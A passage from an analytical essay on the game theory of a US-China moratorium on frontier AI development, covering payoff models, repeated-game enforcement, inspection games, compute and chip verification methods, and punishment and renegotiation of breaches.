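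A nuclear power would fear an AI that could defeat it long before the AI was finished, and might attack the data centres where it was being built. Losing control of such a system would threaten the country that made it as much as anyone else. To produce a decisive lead, its capabilities would have to grow very fast, and control would be hardest during that growth. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have unprecedented power over their own country. A state that cares mainly about its survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning.

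Katzke and Futerman model the choice with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than about 11%. They therefore believe verification could be far from perfect. But the result depends heavily on the 10, which they chose as an illustration. If mutual restraint were worth 2.5, the required chance would be 67%.

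Katzke and Futerman accept that a frightened state might still race to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, building first is the smaller risk. A treaty that brought the chance of China building one below 10% would make holding back the smaller risk. In this example, the United States gains nothing from winning except safety from China. A government that also wanted to dominate others would need a stronger reason to stop, but they exclude that motive by assumption.

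Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that outsiders could verify and audit limits on that development. Babic and Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also call AI competition a stag hunt, although for them part of the prize is avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating the threat from the other side.

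A state in a "trust game" needs confidence about its rival's behaviour, which it can get without thinking well of the rival. The term can therefore make the problem sound softer than it is. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes for two powers that remain suspicious of each other.

The opposing camp thinks the prize outweighs these dangers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "breakout" would be too easy and too tempting for arms control to hold. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence fails unless the chance of AI causing a catastrophe is "well north of 50%", because a country that builds an aligned superintelligence in secret has already won. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes both and answers them with a short calculation.

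Let winning be worth 1, a world in which nobody builds be worth 0, and catastrophe be worth −*D*. If the rival is not building, a state that builds gets 1 with probability 1 − *d* and −*D* with probability *d*. Building alone is worse than mutual restraint when

d > 1 / (1 + D)

Ash's figure of 50% is right for someone who thinks a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good (*D* = 1). If the catastrophe is nine times as bad (*D* = 9), the threshold is 10%. Some heads of AI companies have put the risk at 10% or more.

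The formula does not include the cost of losing the race, so fear of defeat cannot turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. It does mean that a state needs more confidence that its rival will hold back. With *d* = 20% and *D* = 9, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so when losing is worth −1, or at least 71% likely when losing is worth −5. Ash's worry about being left behind is therefore a reason to want better verification, though not to cheat on a rival known to comply.

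*D* can also be much smaller than supporters of a pause assume. Replies to the calculation mention the chance of escaping death from old age, and Bostrom's life-expectancy figures give a *D* of only about 0.03. A leader who reasoned that way would see a prisoner's dilemma at almost any level of risk. But a temporary pause only postpones the gain, so that leader would have a much weaker reason to break it.

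Both sides therefore have a coherent argument, and the evidence about what the governments themselves believe is mixed. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They think the claim that the two countries are racing comes largely from American sources, including technology companies that benefit from it. They note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which would be odd if it believed it was in such a race. They also warn that China might start racing if it became convinced that the United States already was.

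Without inspection or punishment, a government with prisoner's dilemma payoffs will race, and its rival will race in response even if the rival has stag hunt payoffs. One government that values winning highly enough can therefore start a race that the other never wanted.

### The objection that the game ends

Some critics say that pausing is a losing strategy even if everyone takes the danger seriously. Their argument starts from repeated games. Two states in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if they expect to keep meeting indefinitely, because each can punish cheating by refusing to cooperate later. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. It doesn't hold if both states know which round will be the last. Neither can be punished for cheating in that round, so both cheat. That leaves neither with a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to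 every earlier round, so they never cooperate.

Superintelligence could end the repeated game, because a state whose lead grew until no rival could catch up would not have to fear retaliation in later rounds. On this view, nuclear deterrence is a poor guide, because a country that finishes a secret AI project may never face the retaliation that a nuclear attacker expects within minutes.

Under the folk theorem, players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is high enough each time. Some versions of this objection wrongly require a positive probability that the game continues forever. A game with a constant 5% chance of ending each year will almost certainly end some day, but each year the players still have a 95% chance of facing the consequences of what they do.

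RAND's repeated model shows how far this goes. In each round AGI arrives with probability *q*, and until it does the countries collect interim returns from their existing AI. Each promises to stay at the baseline pace until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. Let the interim return per round be *V_b* when both stay at baseline, *V_r* when both accelerate and *V_a* for a country that accelerates alone. Cooperation holds if

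[(1 − q) / q] × (V_b − V_r) + k > q × (0.5 − x) × (A − B) + (1 − q) × (V_a − V_r)

The left side is what a cheater loses in future returns and harm, and the right side is what it gains in the round when it cheats. In the earlier example, a harm of 1 and a gain of 1.6 from accelerating alone made the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma. With those numbers and the three returns set at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, a cheater loses 2.8 and gains 0.52 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, so cooperation holds. Cooperation fails if that chance rises to 90%, because the cheater then loses 1.02 and gains 1.48.

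The threat of future racing therefore deters cheating while AGI seems some way off, but weakens as AGI approaches, so a pause that begins at the last moment would be harder to sustain. But Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any round, whatever the countries do. In a moratorium that both sides keep, nobody is building AGI, so compliance itself delays its arrival and the end of the game.

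Repetition is also unnecessary if a breakout is dangerous enough to the state that attempts it. The states are then in a stag hunt, where neither wants to cheat on a complying rival even in the final round, so cooperation need not unravel from the end. The finite-game objection assumes a prisoner's dilemma, so someone who thinks T is below C can accept its mathematics and still expect a moratorium to hold.

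Critics also make an argument that does not depend on the number of rounds. A government cannot know the chance that its rival is cheating, they say, so it should choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. They conclude that every state should race, because a state that paused while its rival won would regret it enormously. But the same government cannot rule out losing control of its own AI. If winning is worth 1, losing −1, catastrophe −9 and a kept agreement 0, the worst regret from pausing is 2, the difference between losing and winning. The worst regret from racing is 9, which occurs if the government causes a catastrophe when its rival was keeping the agreement. The rule favours racing only if the critic assumes that catastrophe is impossible or not much worse than defeat.

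The models are more reliable about who would cheat. The state most willing to break a moratorium may well be the one that worries least about safety, as in the world of Subversion, where the cautious leader stops while the laggard continues. A moratorium that stopped only the careful developers could leave the most dangerous project with the best chance of winning.

These replies also do not refute the strongest part of the objection, which is that a cheater that wins before anyone notices escapes every punishment. But the central condition already allows for that kind of breakout, so pausing is not always a losing strategy.

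## Detection and the price of inspection

So far the detection probability *p* has been a given number. In practice it depends on how often inspectors look, how much they miss and how much the inspected state lets them see. Even a state that means to comply may want to keep inspectors out, because they can learn things that would help an enemy.

### Why inspectors and cheats both gamble

Inspections take money and effort, so a state would rather not inspect a rival that it knows is complying. But a rival that expects no inspection will cheat, and a rival that is certain of one will comply, which makes the inspection seem unnecessary. In this situation, which game theorists call an inspection game, neither side can settle on a predictable plan, so each acts at random, with odds that leave the other side no better off choosing one option over the other.

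This example uses the payoffs from the first table (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0, S = 0.6) and assumes that an inspection always exposes a breakout. The rival is indifferent between complying and cheating when the chance of an inspection equals the threshold of about 32%. Exposing a breakout raises the inspecting state's payoff by 0.4, from 0.6 to 1.0. If an inspection costs 0.02, it is worth carrying out only when the chance of cheating is at least 5% (0.02 / 0.4). In equilibrium, the state inspects about 32% of the time and its rival cheats 5% of the time.

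In this game, a harsher punishment would not reduce cheating, even if imposing it cost the inspecting state nothing. That state would inspect less often, and the rival would still cheat 5% of the time, because that rate depends only on what inspections cost and achieve. Cheaper inspections would reduce cheating, as would a treaty that fixed the number of inspections in advance. If the treaty required inspectors to look 35% of the time, at random times and places, cheating would never be worthwhile, and they could not save money by inspecting less.

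Real inspections miss some breakouts. If an inspection exposes only 80% of breakouts, the state must inspect 40% of the time to get the same deterrence. If it exposes fewer than 32%, even constant inspection is not enough.

False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they punish compliance. Let *f* be the chance that inspectors wrongly accuse a complying state and its rival restarts the race. Complying then pays (1 − f) × C + f × R, and the central condition becomes

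p ≥ [(T − C) + f × (C − R)] / (T − R)

A false-alarm rate of 10% raises the required detection rate from 32% to 39%, and a false-alarm rate of 30% raises it to 52%. Inspectors can catch more breakouts by acting on weaker evidence, but this also raises the false-alarm rate. With these payoffs, the detection rate has to rise by at least 0.68 percentage points for each extra point of false alarms to keep up with the requirement.

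False alarms also make true ones less convincing. Suppose a rival cheats 5% of the time, and inspectors catch 80% of its cheating but wrongly accuse it 10% of the time when it complies. About 70% of their accusations would then be false, and a government that knew this might hesitate to act on one.

### Too little inspection and too much

A country could in principle let inspectors go anywhere at any time, for much less than the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse because inspectors would also see their weaknesses. Their model has a monitoring state, A, and a state that might arm, B. Each period goes as follows:

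1. A either offers B a settlement of their disputes or takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up, which ends the game.
2. B decides whether to admit inspectors, and accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it can secretly invest in arms. The investment may succeed, in which case everyone soon knows about it.
4. If the investment fails, A may still detect the attempt. Otherwise B can try again next period.

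In an arms control deal, A offers B better terms than it otherwise would, and B does not arm. If A catches B investing, the deal ends. Proposition 2 covers deals without inspectors, in which A relies on satellites and spies. Such a deal is possible if and only if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × Y ≥ −k + δλ × (Wₙ − Vₚ)

- **δ** is the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 next period.
- **λ** is the chance that one period's investment succeeds.
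- **τ** is the chance that A detects an investment in the period when B makes it.
- **Y** is the surplus, or how much better off the two states together are with the deal than after its collapse. Coe and Vaynman call it S, a letter already in use here.
- **k** is the cost of one period's investment.
- **Wₙ** is what B could get from conflict once it had armed.
- **Vₚ** is what B gets if A catches and punishes it. Wₙ − Vₚ is therefore B's gain from success.

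The right side is B's temptation, the expected gain from investing minus its cost. The left side is what B risks. A can reward compliance with at most the whole surplus, and B loses that reward if its investment succeeds and becomes obvious, or if the investment fails and A detects it.

Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, Y is 2, k is 0.1 and the gain from success is 4. The right side is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.28. The left side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2 = 0.19 + 1.71τ. The deal holds if τ is at least 0.09 / 1.71, or about 5% per period. If the gain doubles to 8, the right side rises to 0.66 and the required detection rate rises to 0.47 / 1.71, or about 27%, which is roughly five times as high.

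Both rates understate A's overall chance of detecting B, because B usually needs several periods to succeed and risks detection in each. If B kept trying until it succeeded or was detected, the lower rate would give A a 32% chance of detecting B before it succeeded, and the higher rate a 71% chance.

The required rate also depends on how quickly investment could succeed. If each period's investment had a 30% chance of success, the required rate would be 35% with a gain of 4 and 121% with a gain of 8, so no amount of monitoring could support a deal in the second case. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that periods are short and success in any one is unlikely, which gives A time to react. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly would dispute that assumption.

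Admitting inspectors raises τ, but what they learn may also help A in a conflict. Proposition 3 therefore adds a second condition for the deal to hold. The value to A of attacking with the inspectors' knowledge, plus the value to B of expelling them and arming, must not exceed what there is to share.

In the example, the total value available is 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. Suppose that without inspections a conflict would be worth 13 to A and 5 to B, and that arming would raise B's value to 13. The deal then survives only if A's value from conflict, after inspections, is no more than about 14.3. Above that, A would rather exploit what it had learned, and B, foreseeing this, would keep the inspectors out. If reassuring A takes more inspection than is safe for B, no deal is possible.

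Refusing inspections is weak evidence of cheating. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman model a state that has no deal and that everyone already assumes is arming. It still keeps inspectors out, because their visits would weaken it in a conflict.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. Almost all the obstruction took place at sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

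Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because a country could quickly turn civilian aircraft and reservists to military use, and only intrusive inspections would have shown whether it was preparing to do so. Britain resisted such inspections. The Admiralty feared they would reveal that some of its stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level".

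Cold War negotiations to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded once satellites could count missile silos. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because satellites could miss mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them in its own factories. It later devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a Soviet plant was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

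These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending was caused by fear of inspection. Coe and Vaynman have good evidence that officials worried about inspections in all three periods. However, they chose the cases themselves and cannot say how many failed negotiations would have succeeded without that worry.

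### Whether AI is too widespread to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, assess 24 weapons technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widely used, they will see much more than they need to check. Technologies with both problems fall into what they call a "dead zone", which includes cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. The only arms control agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

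They put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control its military uses to fail. They suggest that states regulate how others use such technologies instead of which ones others possess.

A moratorium would be easier to inspect in one respect, because inspectors would only have to establish whether anyone was training a system above the limit, not whether it was military or civilian. That makes frontier training more like the production of nuclear material, which looks the same for a power station as for a bomb but has few other uses. Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because of this narrow range of uses. But a large data centre may serve hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies at once, so its inspectors could learn far more than those at a uranium plant. Exemptions for narrow AI would add to the problem, because inspectors would have to distinguish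 permitted computing from forbidden training.

### What inspectors can count

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the verification of AI agreements into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and checking what known chips are doing.

New chips are fairly easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. At present no state could hide a factory capable of making frontier AI chips. If inspectors tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden existing chips only once, when the agreement began.

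That search would be harder. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Investigators who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI has identified the sites of 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

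Smaller hidden clusters are much harder to find. The table lists cluster sizes in H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, and the estimated time each cluster would take to reach two possible limits on training. The lower limit comes from the draft treaty, and the higher one from two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The estimates are based on each chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak.

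| Cluster size | Outward signs | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Very large site, using about 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers or large chillers, about 10 megawatts | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 4 weeks | 79 years |
| 100 H100s | Fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 790 years |

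Satellites can usually find an undisguised cluster of 10,000 H100s. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could deliberately hide a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better.

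A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is therefore much easier to police than the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. A cluster of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could break the lower limit in a month. But a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would use less computation than DeepSeek-R1 did, so it would give its owner little advantage by itself. Deterrence depends on finding any cluster big enough to produce a decisive lead. Nobody knows how big that is, and better algorithms will reduce the size needed over time.

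### What chip counts do not show

A better training method is harder to detect than a data center because it may take up only a few pages of code. It also reduces the number of chips a violator needs, which is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as computation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism for checking such restrictions, but leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. Inspectors could interview researchers and monitor where they work. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could set up checks on personnel quickly but should not rely on them alone.

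Inspectors also need to know what declared chips are computing, without seeing the code and data, which are among their owners' most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a way to do this:

1. Hardware in the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for each piece of data, a short string that fixes its content without revealing it.
2. The two states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre.
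3. The inspected state sends its data there in encrypted form, and computers check that it matches the commitments.
4. Programs test whether the computations followed the rules, and report only the result.

If this worked, it would do for AI what the sensor did for missiles. Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across many small sites and that algorithms improve fast. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons.

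Estimates of how long the hardware would take vary. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build network-traffic monitors in several months, although questions about installing them everywhere remain unanswered. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a monitoring method of this kind, which would supply the raw evidence for later checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding secure processors and tamper-proof casings to existing chips would take one to three years, and that replacing the chips with more secure ones would take two to five.

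Plan A leaves six years between the deal and the pause, which should be enough on any of these estimates. A moratorium that began next year would need cruder methods. If inspectors could not tell what a chip was doing, they could require its owner to switch it off. This is easy to check, but it raises the cost of keeping the agreement.

No single method has to be reliable if several are used together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, each a set of methods that could verify an agreement on its own. Three layers that each caught 30% of breakouts would together catch 66% if they failed independently. Their failures might not be independent, since a small cluster in an ordinary building could escape several layers for the same reason.

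Opinions about systems for verifying AI treaties have become more guarded. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argued that methods from nuclear arms control could give at least five layers of defence against the large-scale use of undeclared chips, and tentatively judged the result highly reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that governments could start now by using methods such as remote video inspections of data centres to check compliance with export controls, so that the methods are tested before a treaty depends on them.

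### Guarantees built into the chips

Chips could also monitor their own use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that each have a second processor inside a tamper-resistant casing. The second processor could certify what the chip had computed, or block forbidden work.

A state might try to corrupt these devices during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random one in every thousand. This would have a 63% chance of detecting corruption in a batch of 1,000 corrupted devices, and a more than 99.9% chance in a batch of 10,000. Random testing is good at catching attempts to equip a large cluster, but a thief might need only one corrupted device to steal a powerful model. A government could also claim to have lost chips that it had moved to a secret site. To prevent this, the devices could require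 a regular licence to keep working, which the issuer would withhold from chips reported missing.

Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement could be stable, and offer a simple model. Let mutual compliance be worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe 0. Let *u* be the value of winning, *d* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first state to break the agreement goes on to win. Neither state gains by breaking it as long as

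u × (1 − d) × w < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as *w* is below 74%. They argue that fast detection would keep *w* close to 50%, because the rival would restart before the violator had much of a lead.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that most states would prefer defeat to catastrophe, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. If defeat is worth half as much as mutual compliance, the limit falls from 74% to 61%.

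Aarne and Petrie argue that chips that only report violations may make for a more stable agreement than chips that prevent them. If chips only report, a state that detects a breakout can restart its own programme at once. If chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly finds a way round them can race ahead while its rival struggles to unlock its own hardware. The argument fails if a few hours of forbidden computing could be decisive, since a report would then come too late. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find it plausible that so short a time could be decisive.

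### Open and closed societies

Outsiders can observe American compliance more easily than Chinese compliance, because journalists, courts and departing employees reveal much of what American companies do. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, conclude that a treaty would bind only one side, because American courts would enforce it while Beijing would cheat to catch up. They also consider AI impossible to inspect, since the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They would rather see the United States and its allies deny China chips and chip-making equipment.

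The phishing example is a good argument against trying to verify how people use AI, but a moratorium would limit training, which leaves more physical evidence. Dodge and Hochberg's examples of leaky export controls are more damaging to the case for a moratorium. Prosecutors in Singapore have charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. A secret programme would use smuggled chips. But Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, denying China chips, depends on the same controls, so the leaks weaken it too.

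The difference in openness is also a reason to want inspections. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States pressed for them in the Cold War partly because it felt its own openness put it at a disadvantage. The two sides need not be equally transparent, as long as each is likely enough to catch the other. Suppose that without inspections China would detect 60% of American breakouts and the United States only 20% of Chinese ones. If each side needs to detect at least 32%, inspections in China would have to add 12 percentage points. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and lists unusual increases in computing power use among the signs to watch for.

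But a closed state also has more secrets that inspectors might discover by accident, so the states that most need inspecting also risk the most by allowing it. China might refuse inspections for the same reason Iraq did, and the United States might again mistake the refusal for proof of cheating. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections would reveal less.

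In Dodge and Hochberg's historical example, the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to respond.

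## Why punishment is weaker than the threat

When governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests in 1961, most of the debate was about how to detect secret ones. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that year in "After Detection—What?" that detection does not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) had listed the reactions a violator might face. World opinion might turn against it, and the injured country might respond politically or take military measures, either to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement or to go further.

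Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because he thought the public forgot too quickly, and he doubted that economic sanctions would work without military measures behind them. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains why Iklé also expected little from restorative measures. They leave a violator no worse off than if it had never signed, so it can gain if it isn't caught and lose nothing if it is. Punitive measures, such as an arms build-up that leaves the violator weaker than before, deter more, but the injured country must spend more on defence and risk a more intense military competition.

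The central condition assumed a restorative response, in which a caught violator faces the mutual race, with payoff R. Iklé's slogan slightly understates the violator's loss because it measures the race against having no treaty. Compared with keeping the treaty, the violator loses C − R, which is 1.5 with the payoffs used so far. Even a restorative response therefore gives a state something to fear if it gains a lot from a moratorium, but not if it gains little.

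### The chance of a response

The central condition also assumed that the injured state always responds to a breakout it finds in time. Let *q* be the chance that it does. The violator then gets R with probability *p* × *q* and T otherwise, so complying pays when

p × q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

To deter a breakout, the chance that inspectors find it in time, multiplied by the chance that the injured state then responds, must still exceed 32%. If inspectors find half of all breakouts in time and the injured state responds to half of those, the product is only 25%. A breakout is then worth 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 3.2 = 2.65, more than the 2.5 from complying. If the chance of a response is below 32%, even perfect inspection cannot deter a breakout.

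A harsher penalty lowers the threshold. If punishment leaves the violator with 0 instead of 1.0, the threshold falls to 0.7 / 3.2, or 22%, and a product of 25% is enough to deter cheating. But harsh penalties usually cost more to impose, so governments may be less willing to use them. If this reduced the chance of a response from 50% to 40%, the product would fall to 20%, below the threshold, and a government would again gain by cheating.

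Penalties also have to grow with the prize. If T is 10, a punishment that leaves the violator with 0 lowers the threshold only from 83% to 75%. Lowering it to 32% would require leaving the violator with about −13.6, a loss several times larger than its total gain from the moratorium. Probably no sanction could impose such a loss on a great power.

Whether the injured state responds depends on what it would lose by responding. In Gan's baseline example, a state that restarts its programme wins back strategic control worth 1.2 on average. It loses 0.6 to extra development spending and 0.2 to the added risk of catastrophe, so it gains 0.4 overall, the difference between R and S. This assumes that a mutual race ends in catastrophe 40% of the time. Above 53%, with nothing else changed, the state would do better to let the violator win, and its threat to restart would not be credible. In Gan's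 simulation of a takeoff scenario from the AI Futures Project, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and the leader would at first rather wait than respond.

Fear of a race therefore makes a moratorium more valuable but weakens the threat that protects it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to drastic enforcement, such as military force. But it argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. This is plausible for sanctions, which a frightened government might gladly impose despite the economic losses. It is less plausible for the threat to restart AI development, because the governments most afraid of a race are the least likely to join one.

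### Punishment over many years

The calculation so far leaves out later years, when the injured state could keep punishing a breach. Suppose the payoffs are yearly, and let *δ* again be the discount factor, which is close to 1 for a patient government and close to 0 for one that cares only about the present.

The simplest threat is the one in RAND's repeated model, a permanent race after any breach. Game theorists call it the grim strategy, and *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, uses it to show how cooperation can last. A state that complies gets C every year. A state that cheats gets T in the first year and R in every later year. In a discounted average, the first year has weight 1 − *δ* and all later years together have weight *δ*, so complying pays when

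C ≥ (1 − δ) × T + δ × R

which rearranges to

**δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)**

This is the same fraction as the detection threshold, 32%. Here *δ*, the weight of the years a violator will spend with R, replaces *p*, the chance that it would end up with R. Almost any government would meet this requirement, because valuing next year's payoff at a third of this year's is enough. In an environmental model published by FAO, the United Nations food agency, the minimum is one half, however many countries take part.

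The formula assumes that the injured state is still able to punish after a year. Let *w* be the chance that the violator has by then gained a lead that nobody can challenge, so that it gets T every year from then on. The condition becomes

δ × (1 − w) ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement holds as long as *w* is no more than 65%. If T is 10, that limit falls to 7%. Long-term punishment therefore works well against breakouts that bring a modest advantage, but badly against those that supporters of a moratorium fear most.

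### The temptation to forgive

The grim strategy is also weak because both states have a reason to abandon it once one of them cheats. The permanent race that follows is worth 1.0 a year to each, while resuming the moratorium would be worth 2.5. Both would therefore gain 1.5 a year by forgiving the breach, and the violator can point this out immediately. But if the violator expects forgiveness, it loses nothing by cheating, because it gets 3.2 in the first year and 2.5 every year afterwards.

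Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that punishments that hurt both players can deter anyone if the players can renegotiate afterwards. They call an agreement "weakly renegotiation-proof" if it never commits the players to one course of action when both would prefer another that the same agreement provides for. The grim strategy fails this test because both players would always prefer cooperation to a permanent race.

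The injured state might refuse to forgive because it fears more cheating, even though with these payoffs it could tolerate frequent cheating. If its rival cheated every second year, the injured state would still average 1.55 a year, more than it would get from a permanent race, as long as no single breach was decisive.

A punishment works better if the injured state wants to carry it out. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) showed that sufficiently patient players can always find such a punishment. In the simplest version, the violator pauses for one year while the injured state advances, and then both resume the moratorium. The table compares the three outcomes, with the violator's payoff first and the injured state's second.

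| After a breach | Year of breach | Next year | Every later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent race | 3.2 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Forgiveness | 3.2 / 0.6 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
| One year of penance | 3.2 / 0.6 | 0.6 / 3.2 | 2.5 / 2.5 |

The injured state now gets 3.2 in the year after the breach, more than the 2.5 it would get by forgiving, so the violator cannot talk it out of the punishment. To see whether this deters cheating, compare what the violator gains and loses. It gains T − C = 0.7 in the year of the breach and loses C − S = 1.9 in the year of penance. Cheating does not pay if

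δ ≥ (T − C) / (C − S) = 0.7 / 1.9, or about 0.37

The violator must also be willing to do penance. If it refuses and keeps advancing, it gets 1.0 instead of 0.6 this year, but it still has to do penance next year before cooperation can resume. That lowers its payoff next year by 1.9, so it does better to accept penance now if *δ* is at least 0.4 / 1.9, or about 0.21. Any government patient enough to be deterred would therefore also accept penance.

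A discount factor of 0.37 is only slightly more demanding than the 0.32 needed for the grim strategy, and a somewhat harsher penance removes the difference. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) notes that players in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation at exactly the same discount factors whether or not they can renegotiate. In theory, then, renegotiation need not weaken a moratorium.

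Agreements are harder to sustain in some other games. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that agree to keep prices high. A deal to share the full monopoly profit survives renegotiation only if each firm gets at least almost a third of it. A firm with a smaller share has so little to lose that its partner cannot punish it enough without hurting itself. A state that gained little from a moratorium might be hard to punish for the same reason.

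### Why AI makes penance difficult

Penance requires the injured state to advance, which is what the moratorium prohibits. That suits a state that values a lead, but many supporters of a moratorium think advancing is dangerous for whoever does it. Suppose the injured state values a year of advancing while the violator pauses (its T) at 2.0, as in the stag hunt. Forgiving is worth 2.5 to it, so it forgives. A reckless violator that knows its rival is cautious can count on being forgiven. A year of unrestrained development would also endanger the rest of the world, which had done nothing wrong.

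The punishment also depends on the violator accepting it. The calculation assumed that the violator would eventually have to submit to regain cooperation, but a violator with a decisive lead no longer needs cooperation. It can refuse and collect 3.2 every year, while penance offers 0.6 followed by 2.5. Penance can therefore deal with a breakout that inspectors catch early, but not with one that has already succeeded. Even after an early catch, the injured state would need to verify that a government that had just cheated had really paused.

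A transfer would avoid some of these problems. Both states could keep the pause while the violator handed over money or chips, so the injured state would gain from enforcing the rules without racing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a transfer of about 0.8 made one year after the breach would cancel the 0.7 gained by cheating, assuming every breach is discovered. If some went undetected, the transfer would have to be larger. The injured state would still need a way to make the violator pay, and a violator with a decisive lead could refuse this too.

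*Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* examines what happens when one player proposes forgiveness and the other refuses, a case that earlier theories of renegotiation left out. If a refusal led to better terms for the state that refused and worse terms for the state that asked, a violator might not dare to ask. Governments would have to treat a request for leniency as a further offence, which seems hard to keep up when both sides would gain from a deal.

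### Who pays to punish

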